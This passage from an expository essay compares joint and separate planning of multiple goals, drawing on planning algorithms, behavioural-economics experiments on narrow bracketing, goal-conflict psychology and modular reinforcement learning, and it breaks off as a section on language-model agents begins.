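Two restrictions bring the whole process back to *n*³. Actions must fall into classes so that they can merge exactly when they belong to the same class, and the classes must have a consistent order so that one merger never prevents another. Machining often meets both restrictions, because drilling always comes before finishing a hole. John's errands do not meet them, because if he replaces "drive home from the bakery" and "drive to the dairy" with a direct trip, he can no longer combine the trip home from the dairy with the trip to the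 bakery. A simpler method that merges actions from start to finish still finds his 3.5-mile route.

Merging keeps most of the saving from separate planning, even though the activities interact. In the earlier example of four activities with three steps each, the separate searches examine 108 sequences. Merging the twelve actions then takes about 12³ = 1,728 computing steps, whereas a joint search would examine 8.9 trillion sequences.

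The agent may miss a better result if it keeps only one plan per goal. Suppose a grocery 1.25 miles from John's home sells both bread and milk. A trip there takes 2.5 miles and a trip to the bakery or the dairy takes only 2, so each separate planner would reject the grocery. But John can buy both things there in one 2.5-mile trip, while separate errands take 4 miles. The price of autonomy is now 4/2.5, or 1.6.

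Keeping several plans per goal makes the search harder. Yang and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any combination of plans works is NP-hard, with or without the two restrictions. Their program therefore calculated a lower bound on the final cost of each partial combination and always extended the one with the lowest bound.

Yang and colleagues tested it on a machining problem with up to three plans for each hole. With 18 holes, the search space had about 250 million nodes, and the program expanded 250 of them on average. Each additional hole multiplied the space by about 2.9 but the work by only about 1.4. The holes were random, which they expected to be harder than real designs. The biologist could get some of the same benefit by drawing up two or three possible timetables for each activity before comparing them.

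### Planning in parts that exchange messages

Merging plans comes too late if the planners started from incompatible assumptions. *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs* (Guestrin and Gordon, 2002) describes a form of factored planning in which the planners exchange messages while they work. Each planner handles a small group of variables and shares some of them with its neighbours.

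In one example, a car has one planner for its speed and another for its engine. The speed planner calculates how much engine power it needs, but only the engine planner can provide it.

1. Each planner makes a plan for its own part.
2. The planners calculate rewards for neighbours' actions that help them and penalties for actions that harm them. They also pass on statistics about the plans they are considering.
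3. They revise their plans in light of these messages and repeat the exchange until the plans stop changing.

If supplying the power turns out to take too many resources, the speed planner has to use less. These messages can carry more information than a shared price, because a reward can depend on the particular action and on the state of the shared variables.

The saving can be very large. Suppose ten parts form a chain, and each has eight yes-or-no variables, one of which it shares with the next part. The whole system has 71 variables and about 2.4 × 10²¹ possible states, but each planner has to consider just the 256 states of its own part.

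The method works efficiently only if each part has few variables. The parts must also form a tree, and neighbouring parts must agree on how their shared variables behave. Guestrin and Gordon guarantee that the result will match the plan from a particular centralised approximation, but not that it will be the best possible plan.

Full joint planning gives one planner all the information and lets any choice depend on any other. It can handle every kind of interaction between activities, but it fails when the search takes too long or the plan changes too often to be worth maintaining.

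### What belongs inside one agent

Bryson proposes in *Where Should Complexity Go?* that parts of a system that need extensive real-time coordination should usually belong to a single agent. Separate agents make more sense when communication between them is slow, resource-intensive or unreliable, and their messages should then be simple.

Bryson draws on the behaviour of animals, which act in complicated ways but mostly exchange simple signals. To direct another deer's footsteps, for example, a deer would need to know how far the other can jump and how tired it is, and to send detailed instructions fast enough to be useful. It is easier for the other deer to choose its own steps.

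Negotiation between unlike parts also takes work to set up, because a designer has to describe each part in terms that all the others can use. Bryson argues that setting the priorities directly would take about the same effort. Negotiation is more useful between similar agents that already share a standard, such as money.

Bryson also simulated 16 animals with two goals, to groom each other and to wander alone. When an animal held still while another groomed it, the group spent its time better than without communication. Further communication did not help. When an animal also held still while the other approached, the approach took about as long as before, but the animals spent less time grooming. The simulation did not compare one agent with several, so it is only indirect evidence for the rule, and Bryson calls for more formal study.

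The parts of a single agent can work without a joint plan. Bryson's simulated animals each have separate modules for moving, grooming and exploring, and a fixed list of priorities determines which one acts. Some learning agents use an arbiter to choose between separate learners.

### Combine arrangements

The biologist can use different arrangements for different activities. The laboratory, teaching and the parent's care belong in one plan because they have the strongest links. Planning them together could save an estimated 90 of the 120 hours a year that a single plan for all activities could save. Retirement saving and house repairs mainly compete for money, and a shared price could save up to 18 more hours. A rule that the bathroom must be finished before the parent comes to stay would save another three.

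Together these arrangements could save up to 111 hours if the estimates for the separate links are right. The joint timetable for three activities takes about five hours to make. Trying four prices for the other two activities takes the biologist two more hours, at 15 minutes per activity per price. The total is seven hours, compared with 31 to plan all five activities together.

The table matches each pattern of coupling to the arrangement that handles it with the least planning.

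| How the activities are coupled | Arrangement | What crosses between them | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all, or through a resource that each needs in steady amounts | Fixed budgets | Each activity's share | Needs change, or the shares were badly chosen |
| Through a divisible resource, with changing needs | Shared price | The price and the amounts requested | Projects need a large amount or nothing, or timing matters |
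| Through the agent's attention, while idle activities stay the same | Gittins index | One score per activity | Switching has a cost, or there is a deadline |
| Through the agent's attention, while idle activities change | Whittle index | One score per activity | An activity has no index, or common events affect them all |
| Through a few predictable clashes over order | Rules agreed in advance | The rules | The best plan would break a rule |
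| Through actions that can be shared or combined | Merging finished plans | One or more plans per activity | The plans form a loop, or the planner has discarded the plan that would merge best |
| Strongly inside small groups that share a few variables | Factored planning | Rewards, penalties and statistics about plans | The groups are large or share many variables |
| Strongly among nearly all activities | Full joint planning | Everything | Search or upkeep takes more than the plan gains |
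| Through constant adjustments in real time | One agent with separate modules | Signals inside the agent | The parts are far apart or communicate slowly |

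## Check the estimates against how people handle several goals

People have many goals and limited computation, so researchers can observe whether they plan for their goals together or separately. If people weighed results against planning effort, they would split a problem when the reduction in effort outweighed the worse results, and otherwise plan for the parts together. Experiments on finding routes fit this prediction fairly well. In experiments with money, however, people often make choices separately even when combining them would take very little thought.

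### Dividing a route

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested whether people divide a task in the way that makes planning easiest. In their example, someone wants to go from work to the post office, a trip they rarely make. They can plan a route to a familiar café, then another from there to the post office. The walk may be a little longer, but it takes less thought to plan.

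Correa and colleagues score a plan *π* that took *t* steps of search to find as

*R*(*π*) − *t*,

where *R*(*π*) is minus the length of the route. A subgoal that adds two steps to the walk and saves ten steps of search therefore raises the score by eight. The best subgoals are those with the highest average score over all the trips a person might make. This is the earlier comparison of a plan's value with its search cost, except that it counts a step of walking and a step of search as equal, which may not be true for a real person.

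Whether a subgoal helps depends on how the agent searches. A breadth-first search examines every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. On an open grid, 221 squares lie within ten steps of the start, but only 61 within five. Splitting a ten-step search into two five-step searches therefore reduces the number of squares examined from 221 to 122. In an example from *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a subgoal cuts the number of squares visited from 49 to 26.

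A subgoal has the opposite effect on a random walk, in which the agent keeps moving to a random neighbouring place until it reaches the goal. Suppose rooms A, B and C all connect to one another. A random walker needs two moves on average to get from A to C. If it has to visit B on the way, it needs four, because it may enter C before B and have to leave again. A subgoal never shortens a random walk, and it lengthens the walk unless every route to the goal passes through it.

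Correa and colleagues calculated the best subgoals for all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight places and compared them with the predictions of other theories. In Solway and colleagues' theory, the best division is the one that allows the shortest description of the best routes. Tomov and colleagues' theory is based on groups of places with many connections within each group and few between them. Earlier studies had mostly used networks with an obvious bottleneck between two clusters, where all these theories predict nearly the same subgoals.

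The experiment used 30 networks drawn at random from those with enough long trips. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 found their way well enough to be included. Each person made 60 trips on one network, half of them between places with no direct connection. During a trip, they could see only the connections from where they stood. Afterwards, they said which place they would pass through and which they would set as a subgoal for ten trips.

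The run-time model predicted these answers better than either rival theory when it assumed a search that goes one level deeper at a time, but worse than both when it assumed a random walk. Betweenness centrality, the share of shortest routes that pass through a place, predicted the answers better still. It usually picks nearly the same subgoals as the run-time model and takes far less computation, so people may be using something like it as a shortcut. But calculating it requires finding the shortest route between every pair of places, which the participants probably did not do.

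The evidence rests mainly on what people said, and the instructions told them that subgoals might help. Where several shortest routes existed, participants went through their stated subgoal 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% expected by chance, so what they said was related to what they did, but only weakly. Correa and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that asked people where to put a bus stop for making deliveries. On one network, people overwhelmingly chose the bottleneck, although no subgoal would have saved a breadth-first search any work. Their answers to that question may not show how people plan.

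Each of these trips has only one goal. Someone who walks to the post office by way of the café still wants to reach the post office, so the results are better evidence about subgoals than about separate life goals such as a career and a family.

### Choosing one gamble at a time

Psychologists and economists say that people bracket narrowly when they decide one choice at a time, without regard to their other choices. People who consider the choices together bracket broadly. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated a well-known test of this by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants saw two choices on the same sheet and knew that the results would be added together:

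- They could have a sure gain of £2.40 (A) or a 25% chance of gaining £10 (B).
- They could have a sure loss of £7.50 (C) or a 75% chance of losing £10 (D).

The totals show that A and D are a bad pair, even though each is attractive on its own. A is safe and pays almost as much as B does on average, and D offers a chance of losing nothing.

| Pair | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain £2.40 | lose £7.60 |
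| B and C | gain £2.50 | lose £7.50 |

B and C together have the same odds as A and D, but leave the person 10p better off in every outcome. This makes A and D a dominated pair, which nobody who prefers more money to less has a reason to choose. When 53 people played for real money, 28% chose A and D and 11% chose B and C. Another 45 people chose from a list of all four pairs with the totals worked out, and none picked A and D. In a survey of the American public that used imaginary dollar amounts 100 times as large, listing the totals cut the share choosing A and D from 66% to 6%.

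Separate presentation does not explain every such choice. Rabin and Weizsäcker have no good explanation for another of their examples, in which 29% of people chose the dominated pair even when shown the totals.

The 10p loss comes from treating the same risk differently in the two choices. D is B with £10 taken off each outcome. Someone who chooses A gives up 10p on average to avoid the risk in B, then accepts the same risk in D, although avoiding it would cost nothing on average. If they swapped both choices, they would carry the same risk and keep the 10p. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that a similar pair of choices exists for anyone whose willingness to pay to avoid a risk changes when a fixed sum is added to every outcome.

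People whose willingness to pay stays the same lose nothing by deciding separately. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* gives a general condition under which bracketing makes no difference:

*U*(*X* + *Y*) = *U*(*X*) + *U*(*Y*).

The value of two bundles together is then the sum of their separate values, as it is for activities that do not affect one another.

A person who chooses A and D is clearly not combining the choices, but this does not show what they are doing instead. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, designed experiments in which narrow and broad bracketing each make predictions that can fail. Participants divided money between risky assets in one experiment and between two strangers in another. In a third, they bought imaginary apples and oranges and earned

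0.4 × (√apples + √oranges)² dollars.

In one round of this shopping experiment, a participant had 30 tokens for a shop where each fruit cost 3, and 24 tokens for a shop where apples cost 3 and oranges cost 2. Someone who plans for each shop separately buys five of each fruit in the first and four apples and six oranges in the second, and earns $15.96. Someone who plans for both together buys ten apples in the first and twelve oranges in the second, and earns $17.56. The integration gain is 10%, well within the range that researchers have measured in supply chains.

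Across the three experiments, 40% to 43% of participants behaved consistently with narrow bracketing and at most 16% with broad bracketing, while many fitted neither exactly. The published paper assigns each person to the model that describes them best, adjusting for how wide a range of behaviour each model allows. On this measure, 74% of people bracket narrowly, 13% bracket broadly and 6% fall in between. Rabin and Weizsäcker had estimated from their survey that people made 89% of decisions narrowly, but they had to assume everyone had the same preferences.

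In Ellis and Freeman (2020), complete separation best fitted the shopping choices of 64% of participants, and complete integration best fitted those of 24%. Nobody fell in the middle of the scale. People seem to follow one of two procedures, rather than giving partial weight to the links between their choices.

### How limited attention can justify separate decisions

Some people keep separate budgets for food, clothes and entertainment, although they could move money between them. *Choice Simplification* (Kőszegi and Matějka, 2020) shows how such mental budgets can arise in someone who uses limited attention well.

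In their simplest model, a person decides how much of two goods to buy, say restaurant dinners and theatre tickets. They know what they like on average, but their tastes vary from month to month. Before buying, they can find out only one thing, such as which good they prefer this month or how much they want the two in total. The relative value of these two pieces of information is

(value of knowing which) / (value of knowing how much) = (1 + *θ*) / (1 − *θ*).

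Here *θ* lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if the goods are substitutes, so that having more of one makes the other less valuable, and negative if they are complements, which are worth more together.

If *θ* is 0.5, knowing which good the person prefers is worth three times as much as knowing how much they want in total. They therefore think only about which good to choose and keep the total fixed. With an average taste of 4 in the model, they go out four times a month, whatever their mood. If their taste for dinners exceeds their taste for plays by 1 one month, they have three dinners and see one play.

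For complements the ratio is below 1, so the person thinks about the total and always buys the goods in the same proportions. Kőszegi and Matějka use this to explain why some people divide their retirement savings equally among the funds on offer. Funds that invest in different assets are complements because owning them together spreads the risk.

This theory predicts that people will set budgets for groups of close substitutes and use fixed mixes for complements. Someone who had merely failed to notice that money is interchangeable would have no reason to group goods this way. Kőszegi and Matějka also expect people to set time budgets for tasks that can replace one another. For example, the biologist might fix the weekly hours for research and think only about how to divide them between two experiments that could answer the same question.

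Budgeting works in the model only if the person already has a fairly settled idea of what money is worth elsewhere, which acts much like a shared price. If they are very uncertain about that value, it becomes worth thinking about total spending. Surveys show that many households keep separate budgets, but this alone does not show that they group goods by how well one replaces another. The model cannot explain why people might spend a bonus differently from the same amount of salary.

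Lian (2020), in *A Theory of Narrow Thinking*, offers a different mechanism. Kőszegi and Matějka's shopper makes every decision with the same incomplete information, but Lian's has different information for each one. For example, the shopper knows the price of food when buying food but only vaguely remembers the price of petrol, and the reverse is true when buying petrol. Lian analyses this person as a team of selves with the same aims, each of whom makes one decision and has to guess what the others know.

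Suppose a 10% rise in the price of food would cut food purchases by 10% if petrol purchases stayed the same. If the shopper adjusts petrol purchases too, this affects how much food they want, which in turn affects petrol, and so on. The total cut in food purchases is

10% / (1 − *λk*),

where *k* measures how strongly the two purchases affect each other and *λ* measures how well the shopper remembers the food price when buying petrol. With *k* = 0.5, a perfect memory (*λ* = 1) gives a cut of 20%, and no memory at all (*λ* = 0) gives 10%, as if the shopper had ignored the link. A memory halfway between gives about 13%.

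Lian's shopper responds wrongly to particular price changes but makes the right decisions on average, whereas a plain mistake could bias decisions in the same direction every time. The model also predicts more separation when people make their decisions in different states of mind or have less mental capacity, and less when a price changes a lot, because remembering the price is then more useful.

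In this model, stronger links make the problem worse if the shopper's information stays the same. An agent that could choose how to arrange its decisions would make the most strongly linked ones together, so that they draw on the same information.

### Telling an efficient split from a mistake

People who split decisions because it is efficient should switch to joint planning when it gains them more or takes less work, whereas people who split them by mistake may not. The stakes in the experiments with real money were low enough that separate decisions could have been efficient. Choosing the dominated pair of gambles lost 10p, which is worth 24 seconds to someone who values their time at £15 an hour. In the shopping example, joint planning gained $1.60, but Ellis and Freeman paid out only one of five rounds, so the average gain was 32 cents, worth about 77 seconds at $15 an hour.

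If people weigh gains against effort, they should combine choices more often as the stakes rise. Rabin and Weizsäcker tested the gambles with imaginary payments, and the share of students who chose the dominated pair rose from 34% to 54% when the amounts were 100 times larger. The loss was then £10, enough to pay for 40 minutes of thought. But because the payments were imaginary, thinking harder earned the students nothing in either version.

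Giving people lists of totals makes the work easier and changes their behaviour. This fits an efficient split, because the adding is already done, but it fits a mistake equally well, because the list also alerts people who had not noticed that the choices should be combined. Ellis and Freeman could not separate these explanations either. Their narrow bracketers may have wanted to simplify the task, or may not have known how to combine the choices or that doing so would benefit them.

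Rabin and Weizsäcker's survey also provides a rough test of Lian's prediction about different states of mind. Some people saw a pair of choices on one screen, and others saw them on separate screens with four other tasks in between. When the choices were apart, 44% of people chose the dominated pair, compared with 53% when they were together. A different pair of choices showed the opposite pattern, with 43% apart and 36% together. Everyone had to read all the choices before making any, which may have weakened the effect of separating them.

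Lian's theory also has trouble explaining why people decide separately when both choices are on the same page, because they would have to lose track of information in front of them. Ellis and Freeman point out that people in Lian's model still take into account what they expect to choose elsewhere, whereas a narrow bracketer acts as if there were no other choice.

Rabin and Weizsäcker found that education had no significant effect on how often people chose dominated pairs, which suggests that limited mental capacity may not be the main cause. The kind of task seems to matter more. In Ellis and Freeman's 2020 results, 28% of participants bracketed broadly when shopping, compared with 10% when dividing money between strangers and 3% when choosing risky assets. The shopping task had a right answer, while the other two depended on taste. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may be more likely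 to combine choices when they see them as a problem to solve.

Practice may help a little. In the shopping experiment, 52 participants came closer to the best joint plan in their second two-shop round than in their first, and 35 moved further away. The other two experiments showed no such improvement.

These results suggest that people decide separately out of general habit, rather than calculating each time whether they should. The habit may be efficient, because most combinations of choices in daily life would not be worth adding up. But people seem to keep to it even in the few cases where they would only need to add up four totals.

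Experimenters could test this more directly by offering to sell participants the list of totals. Participants who split their choices efficiently would buy it when they expected to gain more than its price, while those who had not noticed that the choices interact would not buy it at any price.

### Whether personal projects form one whole

Gambles and shopping take minutes, while people pursue careers and friendships for years. Psychologists who study such goals usually arrange them in a hierarchy. *Study protocol for an adapted personal project analysis* (2022) gives the example of a person who exercises to become fit and wants to be fit in order to be healthy, a goal that reflects their values. Two goals can help each other, have no effect on each other or conflict, even if they share a higher aim.

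In 1988, Robert Emmons and Laura King published two studies of conflict among what they called personal strivings, the things a person is typically trying to do. Students with more conflict between their strivings reported more negative moods and more physical complaints. They were also less likely to act on conflicting strivings, but spent more time thinking about them. That extra thought could be part of the ongoing computation that separate goals require, although people who tried to fit everything into one plan might think for just as long.

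Michaela Riediger and Alexandra Freund say two goals conflict when pursuing one makes success in the other less likely. They measured conflict and facilitation separately because the same goals can both hinder and help each other. Research and teaching, for example, compete for the biologist's time, but one batch of cell cultures can serve both. In Riediger and Freund's studies, people with more conflict between their goals had lower well-being, and people whose goals helped each other pursued them more actively.

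Other studies also suggest that facilitation matters more than conflict for what people do. According to *Goal conflict, goal facilitation, and health professionals' provision of physical activity advice* (2011), several studies that followed people over time found that facilitation, but not conflict, predicted how much they exercised, even after accounting for their intentions and attitudes. However, university professors with more conflict between teaching and research did less well in their research.

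Some findings about conflict between goals may instead reflect how much the goals help each other. In a study of managers, those with higher conflict scores were less likely to reach a goal they had set themselves four months earlier, a medium-sized effect. If the effect is a correlation, medium usually means about 0.3, so conflict would account for about 9% of the differences in success. But the study used a single scale from helpful to conflicting, and the average score was on the helpful side, so many managers with high scores may have had goals that helped each other less, rather than goals that clashed.

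Newer results on well-being are mixed. *Why are hedonists less happy than eudaimonists* (2023) reports that goal conflict did not significantly lower people's satisfaction with life. Most earlier studies, but not all, had found that it did. *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing* (2021) examines whether the effect depends on mixed emotions and on how abstractly people think about their goals. Gorges and Grund reviewed 30 years of work in *Aiming at a Moving Target* (2017) and found that researchers define and measure conflict differently, which makes studies hard to compare.

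These correlations do not show whether conflict between goals makes people unhappy, unhappy people see more conflict, or a shortage of money or time causes both. Studies that follow people over time can show that conflict came before a poor result, but not that it caused the result.

A conflict score also measures how strongly goals interfere, not how the person plans. The biologist might report a severe conflict between the laboratory and the parent's care because the two timetables keep clashing, or because the week has too few hours for both. A joint plan could remove the timetable clashes but not the shortage of hours.

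## Check the estimates against agents with one learner or several

Researchers can build one version of an artificial agent that plans its activities jointly and another that plans them separately, then give both the same task. They cannot test the same person both ways over the same ten years. Most comparisons of such agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward over time.

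Many of these agents learn a Q-value for each action in each situation. The Q-value estimates the immediate reward plus all later rewards, which count for less the further away they are. A reward *d* steps away is multiplied by *γᵈ*, where *γ* is the discount factor. A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value when *γ* is 0.9, but only 0.1% when *γ* is 0.5.

A designer can give such an agent several needs in two ways. One learner can maximise a single reward that combines all the needs, which amounts to learning a joint plan. Or each need can have its own learner, called a module, with its own reward. An arbiter then chooses each action based on the modules' Q-values.

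### Four needs on a grid

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the two designs on a task based on homeostasis, the body's regulation of quantities such as water and blood sugar. The agent moves around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. It has four internal levels, one for each resource, and should keep them all at 5. The levels start at 0.5, fall by 0.004 at every step, and rise when the agent moves to a square with the matching resource. The agent sees only its own levels and the nearest nine squares, and must learn during a single run of 30,000 steps.

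While the agent refills one level in that level's corner, the other three fall. The single learner's reward was the reduction in an overall measure of how far the four levels were from 5. Each module's reward depended on one level only. The arbiter added the modules' Q-values for each action and chose the action with the highest total. For example, if the water module's Q-values are 3 for going north and 1 for going east, and the food module's are 0 and 1, the totals are 3 and 2, so the agent goes north.

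Both agents explored by sometimes acting at random. The share of random actions fell to 1% over a period that the experimenters varied from one step to 10,000. The single learner did better when this period was longer. The modular agent did about equally well however long the period was, and with almost no random actions it matched or beat the best single learners. It also reached steady levels sooner.

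Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's actions help the others explore. When thirst is the stronger need, the water module leads the agent to a corner that the food module would not have chosen, and the food module learns what is there.

The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments and more needs. The modular agents coped better when the environment changed and still regulated their levels well as conflicting needs were added. The paper attributes this to their built-in exploration and more efficient representation of the task.

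The second explanation is that each module handles fewer dimensions, which gives the same exponential reduction that planners get when they split independent goals. If an agent distinguishes ten values of each of eight levels, a single learner may have to learn how 100 million combinations affect its reward, while eight modules have only 80 values to learn about in total. The modules in the 2022 experiment did not get this reduction automatically, because each received all the inputs and had to learn which to ignore.

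### How fair the comparison was

In the 2022 experiment, Dulberg and colleagues tried a range of discount factors on the single learner and used the best one, 0.5, for both designs. Both designs also had the same learning rate and about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. If the tuning favoured either design, it favoured the single learner. However, they tuned for four needs in an unchanging world, and the best settings might be different after a change. The single learner was a deep Q-network, a design from 2013, and explored only by acting at random. Other single learners get a bonus for exploring.

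The test of robustness has a more serious problem. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one level at 20. The modular agent kept the other three steady, while the single learner's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover. The overall measure in the single learner's reward was

*D* = √(*e*₁⁴ + *e*₂⁴ + *e*₃⁴ + *e*₄⁴),

where each *e* is a level's distance from 5. A level stuck at 20 adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the root. Raising another level from 4 to 5 then reduces *D* by only about 0.002, whereas it would reduce *D* by 1 if all the other levels were at 5. The single learner's reward for meeting this need is therefore about 450 times smaller, while the module for the same need still gets a reward of 1.

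The formula could explain much of the single learner's failure. If its reward had been based on the sum of the squared distances, it would have kept the full reward of 1.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, made a cleaner comparison. Their agent had to collect five fruits, placed at random among ten possible locations on a grid. They used the same neural network for both designs and tuned the discount factor and learning rate separately for each. The agent did clearly better when it learned a separate value for each location. When each part of the network received only the agent's position and its own fruit, the modular agent improved further and the single learner got worse.

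In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a modular agent scored 25,304 points, compared with 2,423 for a single learner with similar screen preprocessing and 15,693 for a human player. The gap between the two agents overstates the benefit of separate learners, because the modular agent also had hand-set weights for each type of object and exploration bonuses.

### Why independent learners misjudge the future

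A module that uses ordinary Q-learning estimates each action's value as if the module would choose every later action, but the arbiter makes those choices and may follow another module. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this error the "illusion of control", a term from earlier work by Russell and Zimdars.

A two-step example from Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much harm it can do. Suppose an agent can take food, take water or wait. Food and water are each worth 10, and the episode ends when the agent takes either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the modules assign these values:

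| Action | Food module | Water module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take food | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take water | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The food module gives waiting a value of 9, calculated as if the agent will take the food at the next step, and the water module does the same for water. The agent can't take both at the next step, but the arbiter adds the two values and selects waiting. At the next step the values are the same, so the agent waits forever.

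A tie does not explain why the agent is stuck. If the water were worth only 6, waiting would still have the highest total, 14.4. Laroche and colleagues also point out that adding randomness to the agent's choices would not help.

The same thing happened in an experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues. Their agent stood directly below a treasure that would end the episode and kept walking into a wall. The treasure module's estimates were based on collecting the treasure later, and the gold module's were based on fetching some gold first. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that independent learners can do arbitrarily badly, even with unlimited training.

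A lower discount factor reduces the error because later actions count for less. Laroche and colleagues tested this in a maze game with 75 possible fruit locations and two ghosts. The whole game has about 10²⁸ states, but the module for one location considered only 152. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. At 0.4 it played almost perfectly. However, a fruit ten steps away then keeps only 0.01% of its value, so a little noise in the rewards was enough to stop the agent from detecting distant fruit.

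Dulberg and colleagues' modules make the same error, but it matters less in their task. An agent that eats can still drink afterwards, and the discount factor of 0.5 limits how far false expectations about later steps distort the values.

### What the repair requires

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already found a repair. Each module keeps its own reward but learns the value of what the whole agent will do. An independent module *i* moves its estimate towards

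*rᵢ* + *γ* maxₐ *Qᵢ*(*s*′, *a*),

where *rᵢ* is its reward, *s*′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the module's own options. In the repaired version, it moves the estimate towards

*rᵢ* + *γQᵢ*(*s*′, *a*⁺),

where *a*⁺ is the action that the arbiter will choose. If the arbiter would choose food at the next step, waiting is worth 9 to the food module and nothing to the water module. The total is 9, less than the 10 for eating now, so the agent eats.

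When every module evaluates the same future behaviour, their values add up to the value of that behaviour for the whole agent. The arbiter then compares the same totals that a single learner maximising the sum of the rewards would compare. Russell and Zimdars showed that the modules reach the joint optimum if they use Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next.

With Sarsa, the estimates also reflect the agent's random exploratory actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore update the estimates using the action with the highest total, and they prove that this version converges to the optimal behaviour when the agent stores its values in a table. In a simulated lunar landing, their agent learned to land safely and consistently, while the independent learners kept getting worse.

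The repair requires the modules to predict what the arbiter will choose, which can depend on all the agent's needs. The food module can't predict whether the agent will eat next without information about how thirsty the agent is. Laroche and colleagues prove that a similar repair reaches the joint optimum if every module receives the full situation, but this may undo much of the reduction in computation that came from considering less. Russell and Zimdars found that in some cases a module can work with far less information. In the maze game, repaired modules that received only the agent's position and information about their own fruit had no guarantee of success, but they played almost perfectly with a discount factor of 0.9.

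An agent with little experience may do better with separate values, despite their error. Laroche and colleagues compared joint and separate values in another fruit-collecting task. When the values were known perfectly, the joint ones led to much better routes. But a network trained on only 1,000 examples learned the separate values more easily, and the advantage of the joint values disappeared. This fits the earlier warning that a bounded agent's joint plan may be worse than its separate ones.

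### Rewards on different scales

An arbiter can add the modules' values only if they are on the same scale. In the earlier example with food and water, the agent went north because the totals were 3 for north and 2 for east. If the designer had measured food rewards in units a tenth of the size, the food module would give 0 to north and 10 to east. The module would act as before on its own, but the totals would be 3 for north and 11 for east, so the agent would go east.

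Dulberg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all four needs the same starting level, target and rate of depletion. The problem did affect van Seijen and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent. An early version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse, because its learned avoidance of ghosts outweighed the few pellets left at the end of a level. The team fixed this by rescaling the values for pellets and other prizes to between 0 and 1 and changing the weight on ghosts from −1,000 to −10.

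An arbiter could ignore the numbers and use only each module's ranking of the actions. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, would then apply. With three or more actions, no rule for combining the modules' rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, rank any two actions using only the modules' rankings of those two, and avoid making one module a dictator.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest an arbiter that learns how much weight to give each need. Such an arbiter would need its own reward, so the designer would still have to decide what counts as a good balance. Q-decomposition also leaves this decision to the designer, because it finds the best behaviour for whatever scales they choose.

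A single learner needs a common scale too, since its designer must combine the needs into one reward. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), developers who train language models for several objectives, such as helpfulness and accuracy, usually add them up with fixed weights.

### Newer comparisons

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 add some support for modular designs, but they are either small or test a different kind of division. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) compares a modular agent with two centralised agents on a two-dimensional task of finding food and avoiding a predator. The modular agent's average score was −2,799, compared with −3,778 and −4,728 for the centralised agents. Each average comes from only six training runs, and the modular agent's range overlaps with that of the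 better centralised agent.

*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) tested robots in a swarm that learned from a selfish reward instead of one that reflects the swarm's interests. The modular learner did as well as before and the other learner did much worse, but the paper has no explanation for the difference.

More training does not always let a single learner catch up. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, agents without modules still did worse than modular agents on unfamiliar versions of a task after ten times as much training. But the modules did not correspond to separate needs, so the result is only indirect evidence about separate goals.

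Single learners may also be able to handle more needs than before. Park and Sung (2025) note in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that most multi-objective methods handle two to four objectives. Their method compresses many rewards into fewer and outperformed earlier compression methods in tests that included a task with sixteen objectives. They did not compare it with using a separate learner for each objective.

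Several newer designs divide the reward but keep a single policy, the rule that chooses the agent's actions. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) learns a separate value for each part of a robot's reward and uses all of them to train one policy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents by scoring each subtask and assigning credit to the steps that mattered for it. The usual training methods give a whole run one score. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, each training step took 10.9% less time with subtask scores than with a single score.

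None of these recent studies compares one learner per need with a well-tuned single learner on a large task. The single-policy designs suggest that an agent can learn about its goals separately and still choose actions by considering them together.

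## Check the estimates against language-model agents

A language model is a program that continues text. A developer turns it into an agent by letting it write commands, such as a web search or a file edit, and giving it the results before it writes the next one. Everything the model reads at each step is its context. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually pay for every token the model reads or writes.

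The same model can work in either arrangement. An assistant might order supplies for the laboratory and book carers for the biologist's parent in one long conversation, where it can use the details of each job while doing the other. Or each job could have its own agent with a shorter context, which learns about the other job only through messages. Passing work on through a message or summary is called a handoff, and it may lose information.

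Most studies of these agents give the system one goal, such as answering a question or checking a ledger, and divide the work among several agents. They measure the overhead of dividing context and control, not the overhead of holding several goals at once. They therefore help estimate the computation needed for search and running, but are much less useful for estimating the integration gain between goals.

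### One agent with the full context

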